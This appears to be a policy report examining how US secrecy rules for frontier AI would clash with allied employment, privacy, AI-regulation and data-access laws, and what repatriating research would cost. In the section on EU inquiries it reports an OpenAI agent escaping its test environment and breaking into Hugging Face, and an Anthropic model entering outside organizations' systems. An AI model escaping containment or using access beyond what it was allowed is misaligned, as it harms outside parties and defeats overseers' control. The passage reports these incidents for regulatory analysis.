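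A 2025 case helps employers less than it appears to. Binary AI, a British start-up with a defense contract, told a Chinese applicant that it was rejecting her "on the sole basis of your nationality". She sued and lost, but the judge found that the company had turned her down because a better candidate accepted the job. That finding is much narrower than the account in *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal* (McCulloch, 2025), which presented the case as a ruling that refusing to employ Chinese nationals in sensitive security jobs is not discrimination.

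A London lab would have a stronger case if the British government set the restriction, because the lab could then cite Britain's own security. If the restriction came only from a US license, the lab would have to convince a tribunal that excluding the researchers was a proportionate way to protect national security, not just a way to keep the license.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic would probably have caused less trouble under this law because it shut out everyone in the London office, including the Americans. An order that let only the Americans back in would be harder to defend.

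### Settlements in Canada, exemptions in Australia

Canadian disputes over the ITAR have tended to end in settlements. Bell Helicopter settled in January 2008 with a person who said the company had refused them an internship because of the US rules, according to *Un règlement intervient avec Bell Helicopter dans le cadre d'une plainte* (2008) by CDPDJ, Québec's human rights commission. The commission argued at the time that the rules themselves infringe the right to equality without discrimination based on ethnic or national origin, in a statement quoted by Export Law Blog.

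In Ontario, General Motors settled with six workers from a division that made military vehicles. All were Canadian citizens or permanent residents, but the company had sent them home because they held other citizenships, according to HR Reporter. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a ruling on whether Canadian law allows an employer to follow the ITAR.

The best-known Canadian ruling concerned a different US security decision. Bombardier refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot of Pakistani origin, because US authorities had identified him as a security threat. Québec's human rights tribunal awarded him more than $319,000, according to *Bombarder Inc. Sentenced to Pay Damages*, published by the province's human rights commission (CDPDJ). An appeal court overturned the award, and in July 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed appeals by Latif and the commission, finding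 too little evidence that his origin had played a part in the decision. But the court warned that a company can't escape liability by blindly complying with a foreign authority's discriminatory decision.

Australia deals with the problem in advance. A company can apply for a temporary exemption from discrimination law, and BAE Systems' *Opportunity exemptions* lists exemptions in four states and the Australian Capital Territory. In the territory's latest one, the ACT Human Rights Commission's *Discrimination (BAE Systems Entities) Exemption 2026* (2026), BAE may ask about nationality and take it into account when assigning controlled work for three years. In return, BAE has to:

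- ask the State Department to approve an excluded person's nationality under the relevant contract;
- explain to people why it is moving them to other work, and take reasonable steps to limit the harm to them;
- warn applicants in job advertisements that US rules may affect them;
- report every year on how many people the exemption has affected and how.

Earlier tribunals drew similar limits. In 2008 a tribunal in Victoria let BAE assign certain work by nationality but not dismiss people on that basis, because it found that BAE could obey the security rules without dismissals. It also let BAE color-code staff passes by nationality but not print the nationality on them (Human Rights Law Centre's *VCAT Considers Exemption under Equal Opportunity Act*). In 2011 the same tribunal accepted that an exemption for Thales might limit the rights to equality and privacy, but found it justified (Human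 Rights Law Centre's *Right to equality and anti-discrimination exemptions*).

An AI developer with an Australian office could apply for a similar exemption. BAE's 2026 exemption covers both the ITAR and the EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, which are the rules most likely to apply to a commercial model. But it is written for a company with contracts for controlled material. A developer whose parent suddenly received an order from the US government might not get an exemption in time.

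### How ITAR section 126.18 eased the conflict

Foreign companies with an ITAR license used to need separate approval for many employees who were dual nationals or came from a third country. The United States eventually changed this rule in response to allied complaints. When the State Department proposed relaxing it, 32 parties sent comments recommending changes. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) reports that the overwhelming majority were unhappy with the old policy and cited conflicts with foreign human rights laws and the burden of compliance.

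The result was section 126.18, which took effect in August 2011. The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, gives an authorized foreign company two main ways to share unclassified defense items with its regular staff:

| | By nationality | By screening or clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People whose only nationalities are from NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland | Employees of any nationality |
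| What the company must do | Usually get a signed nondisclosure agreement | Accept a host-government clearance, or screen for "substantive contacts" and get a nondisclosure agreement |
| When it can use this route | Whenever the conditions are met | When local law prevents it from using the nationality route |

Substantive contacts, as in the similar EAR test, are ties to arms-embargoed countries such as China. Ties to China create a presumption of risk. The State Department said in 2011 that having relatives abroad or taking a personal trip would not automatically disqualify anyone.

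One commenter wanted to keep the nationality test and cited three people whom US prosecutors had charged with passing defense secrets to China. The department replied that all three were naturalized US citizens, so the nationality test for foreign employees would not have caught them, and that all three would have failed the contacts test. That is a good argument for screening, though it assumes the employer would have learned about the contacts.

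Section 126.18 would solve only part of the problem for an AI developer. It covers only people at a foreign company that already has permission to receive the item, so it would not have helped Anthropic's London staff in June. It also doesn't cover classified items, apart from a narrow exemption for British and Australian dual nationals. Just Security recommends the contacts test as a model for vetting at AI labs, but an emergency order can override even the EAR version of that test.

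Screening can also raise discrimination problems. An employer that asks about travel to China will mostly affect people with Chinese backgrounds, even if it asks everyone the same questions. Saab Australia applied for an exemption in Victoria just to ask its staff about citizenship and substantive contacts.

### Data protection and vetting

European data protection law limits what an employer may ask and what it may do with the answers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis to collect personal information, and consent is usually a weak one because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Employers may generally check criminal records only where EU or national law allows it. Answers about allegiance can reveal political opinions, and answers about family abroad can reveal ethnic origin. The GDPR gives both extra protection. Britain kept very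 similar rules when it left the EU.

These limits apply even when the vetting is called a national security matter. The GDPR excludes national security work, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that EU case law confines the exclusion to purely governmental activity. A developer in Dublin that ran its own background checks would still have to follow the GDPR, even if the US government had requested the checks.

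Sending screening results to the United States may also conflict with local privacy law. Section 126.18 requires companies to keep screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request. When commenters on the proposed rule objected that local privacy laws might prevent this disclosure, the State Department replied in the final rule that the records were for government use, not publication, and compared the arrangement to information exchange between police forces. That reply doesn't settle whether a European employer may lawfully hand over the records. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign agency's demand doesn't by itself justify a transfer, though other grounds may.

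Host-government clearance avoids much of this, because the employer learns only whether the person passed, but it is slower.

### The European Commission's access to models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company is based outside the EU. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks.

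Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such an evaluation could involve access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

A defense-style regime would probably restrict weights to a few approved people and log everything they did. The Commission's outside experts must promise confidentiality and follow security protocols, but the regulation doesn't require them to hold a security clearance from the United States or any other country. Today a developer could probably give them the weights of an ordinary commercial model without a US license. If the Commerce Department restricted the model, or Congress made its weights secret,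 the same disclosure could be a crime in the United States.

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The European Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

Compromise is possible because the Commission sets the conditions for access in each decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission could ask to query the model through a secure connection, or send a few named experts to work on the developer's own machines. A developer could also withdraw the model from Europe, but it would lose the customers its European offices exist to serve.

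#### The defense exclusion

The AI Act's exclusion for defense and national security probably wouldn't keep the Commission away from sensitive models. It covers only AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A model that a developer sells to both European businesses and the Pentagon doesn't meet that test.

The exclusion also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the Commission's evaluation powers concern the underlying general-purpose models. The Act protects EU countries' responsibility for their own national security but has no matching provision for another country's secrets. The US government therefore couldn't exempt a commercial model from the Commission's authority just by declaring it vital to American security.

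A version built only for the US military would be safer from examination by the European Commission, because the developer would never put it on the European market. Similarly, according to Verfassungsblog, companies that serve both security agencies and other customers will probably need at least two kinds of system. But a frontier developer's military and commercial versions might share almost all their weights, in which case the Commission could examine most of what the US government wanted to protect by looking at the commercial version.

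#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A model Anthropic was testing got into the systems of three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

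Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission's first requests under the Act cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't escape.

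By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, though it said publicly only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal argument so far is about research, because the Act doesn't apply to testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

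The Commission has a better argument if the company later sold the model or had already released it. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks, and Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. On that view, poor containment during internal work could breach the duty to assess risk. A court might still find that this interpretation removes much of the research exemption's effect.

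The dispute over the research exemption matters for US secrecy because developers' most sensitive weights usually belong to unreleased models. A broad exemption would mostly limit the Commission to examining models that customers can already use, which would keep the conflict with a US regime manageable. If the exemption is narrow, the Commission could ask how developers contain models that Washington hasn't allowed them to show to allied testers.

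The public reports don't mention either company refusing to answer because of US export or secrecy rules. If one did, the outcome might depend on trade politics as much as on law. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets.

### Orders to hand over data or change a product

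Host governments can also demand access for police or intelligence work. Brookings notes that even close allies have legal and intelligence powers that don't always align with US interests, which may include the power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

Britain's dispute with Apple is the clearest example. In January 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to make sure it could give officials access to users' encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice, which under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a communications company to keep the ability to carry out warrants. Such a notice can apply to a company outside Britain, and the recipient normally can't reveal that it exists.

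Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users in February 2025 and challenged the British government's order before a tribunal. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said neither Apple nor the British government had told her about the order before the press reported it. In August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. That autumn the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice limited to British users.

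A similar notice to an AI developer would most likely concern users' conversations, not model weights, because these powers cover communications. It could still require the developer to build a way into a system that US rules required it to keep closed. The secrecy would also be a problem, because a defense-style regime would probably require developers to report threats to their security, as the NISPOM rule on classified contracts does, while British law would forbid them to mention the notice. Ordinary search warrants are a simpler risk, since police with a warrant can enter a data center and take equipment even if it holds an American company's weights.

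#### The complaint about American orders

Europeans make the same complaint about the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order a communications or cloud company under its jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Storing a European customer's prompts in Frankfurt doesn't protect them from such an order if the American parent company can access them. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval.

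US officials need a warrant or other legal process to obtain data under the act, and the company can object. But a European company may break the GDPR by obeying, and a US court can punish it for refusing. The EU has since adopted a comparable power. Its e-evidence rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, let judges and prosecutors in one EU country order service providers to produce data wherever they store it.

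Britain and Australia each have an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act that lets authorities in either country request data directly from companies in the other when investigating serious crimes. Britain's orders under its agreement may not target Americans or people in the United States. The British agreement did not prevent the Apple dispute, because the CLOUD Act leaves whether companies must be able to decrypt data to each country's own law.

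### Can a host country stop technology from leaving?

A defense-style regime might lead a developer to close a foreign lab and bring its code and weights to California. The host government could object to losing technology developed in its country.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and block deals that threaten national security. It covers companies as well as source code, trade secrets and other valuable information. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The act can also cover reorganizations within a corporate group. But a parent that already decided how its London lab used its code could argue that moving the files gave it no new control, so it is uncertain whether ministers could review the transfer.

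Allies have also used investment screening against American buyers. In 2020, France stopped the US company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment. In 2023, it blocked another US company, Flowserve, from buying French makers of valves for nuclear plants. Both deals would have brought in a new owner, whereas American parents already own the labs in London and Zurich.

The Netherlands went further in 2025 with Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Officials feared that the owner was moving technology and production to China, so in September the government used a 1952 law that let it block or reverse the company's decisions. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which threatened to halt production at European carmakers, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. An ally could in theory treat an American developer the same way,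 but it would risk losing access to that developer's models.

Host-country export controls are currently a weak barrier to moving AI model weights back to the United States. The EU's common list of controlled items did not name model weights when the Commission updated it in 2025, and a general authorization lets companies send most listed items to the United States without individual licenses. EU countries can add national controls, as the Netherlands did for some chipmaking equipment. A British or French control on weights would give that country's government a say over their return, but it would also slow the daily exchange with colleagues in California that makes a foreign lab useful.

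#### The EU blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It covers American-owned subsidiaries organized in the EU, such as those in Dublin. The annex does not include the ITAR, the EAR as a whole or the CLOUD Act, which limits the statute's use as a defense against US security rules.

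The European Commission could add a US rule on AI to the EU's blocking statute, which bars EU companies from complying with listed foreign laws, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. A Dublin subsidiary would then break EU law by obeying the rule, while its US parent could break US law if the subsidiary didn't obey. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would cause serious damage. In a 2021 case about an Iranian bank, the EU's highest court told national courts to consider whether applying the statute would cause a company disproportionate losses. Listing a US rule would therefore be more useful as a threat in negotiations than as protection for the subsidiary's staff.

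### Legal ways to reduce the conflicts

Several legal remedies already exist, but they mostly cover defense goods, criminal evidence or government data. The table shows their status as of December 2026. The last column is a judgment about how they would work for AI.

| Remedy | Legal status | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from discrimination law | In force for some defense companies in Australia | Temporary, and tied to particular work |
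| Screening or host clearance under section 126.18 | In force for unclassified ITAR items | Doesn't cover commercial models |
| US license for a foreign regulator to examine weights | Possible under export law, but none is publicly known | Washington could refuse or revoke it |
| Agreement between governments | In force for classified information and criminal evidence | No known agreement covers a regulator's access to weights |
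| Separate local company | In common use | The parent may still control the data |
| Data embassy | In force for some government data | Only a proposal for frontier model weights |

Waivers are the quickest option to arrange. The Commerce Department could have exempted allied regulators and developers' foreign staff from the June order in a few lines. Host governments can also grant exemptions, as Australia has. But the government that grants a waiver can withdraw it, so a developer would take a risk by building a research lab that depends on one.

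An agreement between governments would be more durable. The United States and the EU could agree on where the Commission's experts may examine weights, who clears those experts, and which records each side keeps. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access to frontier models, which might be a starting point. However, negotiations would be slow. The EU and the United States began negotiating on electronic evidence in 2019 and still had no agreement by late 2025.

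A separate local company can help if it really controls its own systems. France's strictest cloud security standard limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent and all of them together to 39 percent, to keep the data out of reach of foreign laws. Google supplies technology on this basis to S3NS, a French cloud company that Thales controls. The French limits work much like the US rules on foreign ownership, but in the opposite direction. A more independent French company would better protect French data from the US government, but the US government would be less likely to let it hold frontier weights.

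#### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that has some of the legal protection of another country's embassy. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. It holds copies of important state databases so Estonia's government could keep working after an attack at home. Luxembourg's authorities can't enter or search the premises without Estonia's permission.

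Gulf countries have used similar ideas to try to attract business customers. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that allows foreign customers' data in its data centers to remain subject to the law of the customers' own country, if Bahrain has approved that country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data centers operate under a foreign state's law by agreement with that state.

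A data embassy could resolve several of the conflicts above, because a host that had given up the right to search the site or seize its machines could not lawfully take the weights. Contractors may keep classified material abroad only in places under US government control. A data embassy might meet that rule if the US government controlled the premises, but not if OpenAI or a Gulf partner did.

The host country would still control the roads and power lines outside a data embassy, so legal immunity would not make up for an unreliable partner. European governments would also be reluctant to create a place on their territory where the AI Act, privacy law and police powers didn't fully apply. The arrangement also protects only a building, so researchers in London would still be working under British employment law even if every file they opened sat in an American data embassy.

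## What would push sensitive work back to the United States, and at what cost?

Repatriation means moving sensitive work, model weights or staff from foreign sites to the United States. As of December 2026, no US law required frontier developers to repatriate research, and the companies were still hiring abroad. The pressure to repatriate comes mainly from people who fear theft. The effect on a researcher in London would vary greatly with the form repatriation took.

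| Form | What changes for a London researcher | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights on US soil | Little, if they can still log in to American servers | Slower service for distant customers |
| Training only in the United States | Little, since they can prepare and watch a training run remotely | More demand for scarce American electricity |
| Cutting foreign offices off from unreleased models | They lose the model they are working on | Most frontier research abroad stops |
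| Moving staff | They must choose between the job and London | Resignations and visa delays |
| Closing sites | They lose the job unless they move | The company also loses a place to hire |

All five forms are about location, but much of the worry in Washington is about nationality. If only people in the United States may use an unreleased model, a Swiss researcher can comply by moving from Zurich to San Francisco. Moving would not give the researcher access under a rule that only Americans may use it.

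### Who wants it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for locking down frontier research in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human researchers within a few years and thought American labs were letting China steal the means to build such systems. The leading Chinese labs would in effect be "in San Francisco and London", Aschenbrenner argued, because China could take the research done there.

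The essay covers both weights and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods behind a model. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the methods could be worth more to China than a computing cluster ten times larger. The proposed defenses include:

- data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, even those that serve customers;
- rooms built to the standard for intelligence secrets for all research staff;
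- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job.

An ordinary London office could not meet these conditions. But Aschenbrenner does not specifically call for closing foreign offices, and in another chapter he would allow the largest clusters to be built in close democratic allies as well as in America. His main objection there is to building them in Middle Eastern dictatorships.

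Officials have concentrated on foreign staff. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a court that Anthropic's use of many foreign nationals to build its models increased the risk from adversaries, because some of them might be subject to their home countries' intelligence laws. He was presumably referring to China, whose law obliges citizens to help its intelligence services. Michael made the statement in a legal fight with one company, while defending the Pentagon's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

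The Information reported in June that officials preparing that month's executive order on AI had discussed limiting foreign employees' access to frontier models across the industry. The final order omitted the proposal, which Just Security attributes to objections from companies. Just Security's account and a longer Chinese one by 董静 (Dong Jing), *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, both rely on The Information's reporting, so they amount to a single source. Neither explains how the limits would have worked or whether they would have exempted citizens of allied countries.

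The reported idea is easier to believe because the Commerce Department's June 12 order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, though officials partly backed down within two weeks.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had "strongly" impressed on the government that building AI takes talent from all over the world. According to Dong, OpenAI's general counsel also warned employees not to coordinate a response with Anthropic or other labs, because of antitrust law. Developers share an interest in keeping their foreign researchers, but that advice makes it harder for them to make that case to the government together.

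### What developers have done so far

There seems to be no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of a frontier developer moving research back to the United States for security reasons. A company might not disclose such a move, so the lack of public cases is only moderate evidence that none has occurred.

Google made the most important move toward the United States, but not for security reasons. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in August that the company was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View to speed up work on Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, now the key executive, had moved to California. Demis Hassabis had shifted to a strategic chairman's role, and some London staff were leaving. Google said London remained an important hub.

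The change could still make a defense-style regime easier for Google to accept. A lab run from California has less need to send its most sensitive decisions through London, although being based in the United States does not make an executive eligible for a security clearance. The change also shows that a foreign lab can lose influence without an order from the US government.

A closer example of a security move is from July 2025, when Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud systems after the news organization ProPublica exposed the practice. But those engineers were maintaining a government system, and China is the main suspected thief, so the case is weak evidence about a research lab in London or Zurich.

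Developers have responded to spying in other ways, such as hiring from US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former intelligence officers can improve security in every office, and hiring them is much cheaper than moving a laboratory.

Meanwhile the foreign offices have grown. In February 2026 OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London, while Google DeepMind had roughly 2,000 employees in Britain (City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*). OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside the United States. The hub would "own key components" of its frontier research, and London staff had already helped develop GPT-5.2 and the coding tool Codex (ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*).

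By April, OpenAI had about 200 people in London across all roles and had taken a permanent office with room for 544, due to open in 2027 (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). On June 11, the day before the order against Anthropic, Constantin reported that American AI companies were taking record amounts of office space in the city (*US AI giants are flocking to London*, 2026).

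Those decisions came before the order, so they can't show how developers reacted to it. OpenAI's growth in Dublin is better evidence. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the company announced 200 more jobs and an applied AI lab there, taking its planned Irish hiring to 450. But an applied lab probably works mostly with finished models, and most forms of repatriation would not affect it. OpenAI's plan to place part of its frontier research in London depends more on Washington not cutting off foreign offices.

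### Satellites after 1999

The United States has tried strict control of a commercial technology before. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies' help with the investigation raised fears that China had learned how to make better missiles. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites under the ITAR from March 1999. American companies then needed State Department approval to sell a communications satellite, or many of its parts, even to a close ally.

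Foreign manufacturers began to design satellites without American parts. The French-led company now called Thales Alenia Space sold an "ITAR-free" satellite, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets without US approval. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008.

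Estimates of the lost business vary widely. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, US space companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to export controls, or nearly $600 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, more than three times as much per year. Companies tend to blame regulation for lost sales, and demand for satellites slumped after the dot-com crash, so the rules probably explain only part of the decline.

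Avoiding American parts was also difficult. In 2013 Aeroflex, a US supplier, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting controlled satellite electronics without the required licenses. Some of its parts had ended up in satellites that Thales Alenia Space sold as ITAR-free, and Thales gave up the product line. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 2014, fifteen years after Congress had tightened controls on them.

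The comparison with satellites fails, first, because AI buyers have fewer alternatives. Satellite buyers could turn to experienced European manufacturers, but no ally has an AI developer that matches the leading American ones. The nearest substitutes are Chinese open-weight models. An ally that wanted a "US-free" frontier model would also need to replace American-designed chips, which is much harder than replacing a few electronic parts in a satellite.

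In another respect, AI developers are more exposed than satellite makers were. An airline or broadcaster that has ordered a satellite is committed for years, while a software company can sometimes switch to another model in a day. If restrictions made American models unreliable, developers could start losing customers much sooner.

That danger comes mainly from limits on sales. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the order to every lab would make frontier models unprofitable to develop, and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. A rule that kept training in the United States but allowed sales abroad would avoid most of the commercial damage.

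### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption controls are a closer match in one way, because encryption software, like model weights, is easy to copy. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition until late 1996 and kept tight limits on exports after that. Companies could usually export mass-market software easily only if it used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

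Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption than the export controls allowed, so some American companies went abroad to build or buy it. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, set up an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired local programmers to make strong products that it could sell from there. Sun Microsystems had already arranged to sell encryption software written by a Russian company. The controls pushed skilled work out of the United States, which is the opposite of what advocates of repatriation want.

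Foreign competitors grew too. A 1999 study led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in late 1997. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated that the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast losses of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Those estimates are too far apart for either to be much use in estimating the cost of AI controls.

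Woodward and Rogoyski consider the encryption controls a failure because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The two researchers think open-weight models pose the same problem, and that experts can take their knowledge of how to build a frontier system to whichever country offers the best rewards and machines.

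Unlike strong encryption, which a few good programmers with ordinary computers could write from published algorithms, a frontier model takes billions of dollars and a huge cluster to train. A London team that lost access to its employer's weights would know a great deal about building another model but would still need that money and hardware. Theft controls can therefore work on AI for longer than export controls worked on encryption, provided the newest methods stay secret and open models remain behind the frontier.

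A developer could in theory copy RSA and have a foreign subsidiary train a separate model without American technology. For most companies that would mean paying for frontier research twice. The arrangement would also be pointless if the US rules covered models trained abroad on American chips, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

### Would the researchers come?

Many overseas staff might not move to the United States. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. San Francisco is more appealing, but some people in London have families, mortgages or other reasons to stay, and there are other employers nearby.

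Where the staff of closed overseas labs would go depends on how widely the rule applies. If only OpenAI had to close its London lab, Google DeepMind could hire the staff, and their knowledge would stay inside an American company. If every US developer had to close its London lab, they would look to British startups, European labs, universities or Chinese recruiters. The broader rule looks fairer to the companies, but more people would end up outside American control.

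A ban on foreign employees would be much more damaging than a ban on foreign offices. Just Security cites an estimate that around 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Nearly three quarters of those China-educated researchers work at American institutions. These figures overstate how many people such a ban would exclude, because they are based on where people were born or studied, and some have since become US citizens or permanent residents.

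China is trying to hire from the same pool. Its Qiming program recruits researchers from abroad, and Beijing has also approached leading scientists with no ties to China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent decline in 2025 alone.

American immigration policy would make a transfer to California harder. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned that the government might target its employees with immigration or visa action because of the company's views on AI policy. Rahman, in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, also reported that the administration had proposed a $103,265 fee on some petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. A judge had blocked an earlier $100,000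 fee. A frontier developer can afford the proposed fee for its best people, but paying it wouldn't guarantee that the government would issue or renew the visa.

Top-level security doesn't necessarily require moving everyone to the United States. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab doesn't need direct access to a frontier model's full weights. The strictest rules would cover only small groups. Aschenbrenner similarly thought that only dozens of people needed the key details of any one breakthrough. If both are right, a developer could keep the weights and its most sensitive methods with a small team in California while staff in London used the unreleased model through a monitored connection. That would cost far less than closing the London lab, though the lab would probably lose some of its most interesting work.

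### Would allies build their own?

Allies already have some reason to look for alternatives to American AI after the events of June. Farrell and Newman, two political scientists whose work Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI, studied how countries exploit control of global networks such as financial messaging. Cutting countries off from a network encourages them to find a way around it, and they do so faster if it happens repeatedly. In satellite navigation, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to the American GPS.

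Frontier AI may cost at least as much to duplicate as a satellite navigation system. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. A frontier model can also fall behind within months, whereas a navigation system remains useful for many years once its satellites are in orbit. A European government that funded a developer would therefore have to keep funding it for its models to stay competitive.

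Bringing sensitive work back to the United States could help new AI developers abroad by leaving experienced researchers available for them to hire. Researchers who had lost their jobs in London or Zurich would know which expensive experiments had failed, so a new developer could avoid repeating them. This would harm the United States, but the harm would be limited while most of the computing power and money remain American. Some of the new developers would also be in countries that the United States trusts with other secrets, which is less worrying than if the same researchers went to China.

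### What would a stolen model cost?

People who favor strict controls reply that a stolen frontier model could do more harm than lost staff and new competitors combined. The worst case in *Situational Awareness* is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could run many copies, catch up at once and perhaps move ahead, which would leave both countries less time for safety work. Nobody appears to have published a credible dollar estimate of that harm.

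The risk of an attempt is easier to support. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission on China in April 2026 that many American AI companies have little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage, and that their business often depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026).

Aschenbrenner argues that keeping the American lead at 90 percent of today's speed is better than losing all of it to theft. That is true if those are the only two options, but neither outcome is certain. Suppose the lead is worth 1 if the secrets stay safe and nothing if they don't, and that security measures cost a tenth of its value. With a chance *p* of theft without the measures and *q* with them, they are worthwhile when

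0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

If the chance of theft is 50 percent without the measures, they are worthwhile only if they bring it below about 44 percent. If the chance is only 5 percent, they aren't worthwhile even if they remove the risk completely.

The calculation is most useful when applied to each decision separately. For example, strict security across a whole company might cut the risk by 30 percentage points, and closing the London lab might account for two of those. Most of the benefit would then come from better security in California, and closing the lab would be hard to justify if it slowed research by 10 percent. Closing it might make sense if London did little essential work or had much weaker security than headquarters.

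Slowing American labs by a tenth can also reduce their lead by more than a tenth. If Chinese labs progress at 80 percent of the current American pace, slowing American labs to 90 percent of that pace halves the rate at which the gap widens. Theft, however, rarely makes a lead worthless, because the thief still needs chips to run the model and the victim keeps its own copy. The first point raises the estimated loss from slowing down, while the second lowers the estimated loss from theft. Whether preventing theft justifies the slowdown depends on how capable the stolen model is.

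The best-known theft case is a poor argument for moving work back to the United States, because the accused engineer worked in California. Aschenbrenner cites the case, the 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national accused of taking AI secrets from Google. He also complains that researchers gossip at parties in San Francisco and that secrets are visible through office windows there. Bringing more people to the city would not fix either problem.

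### One developer under three arrangements

Suppose a San Francisco developer has four foreign operations:

- a London team of 60 researchers who help train its next model, of whom 25 are British, 20 come from elsewhere in Europe or from Canada, and 15 come from China, India and other countries;
- a Tokyo sales office that uses only finished models;
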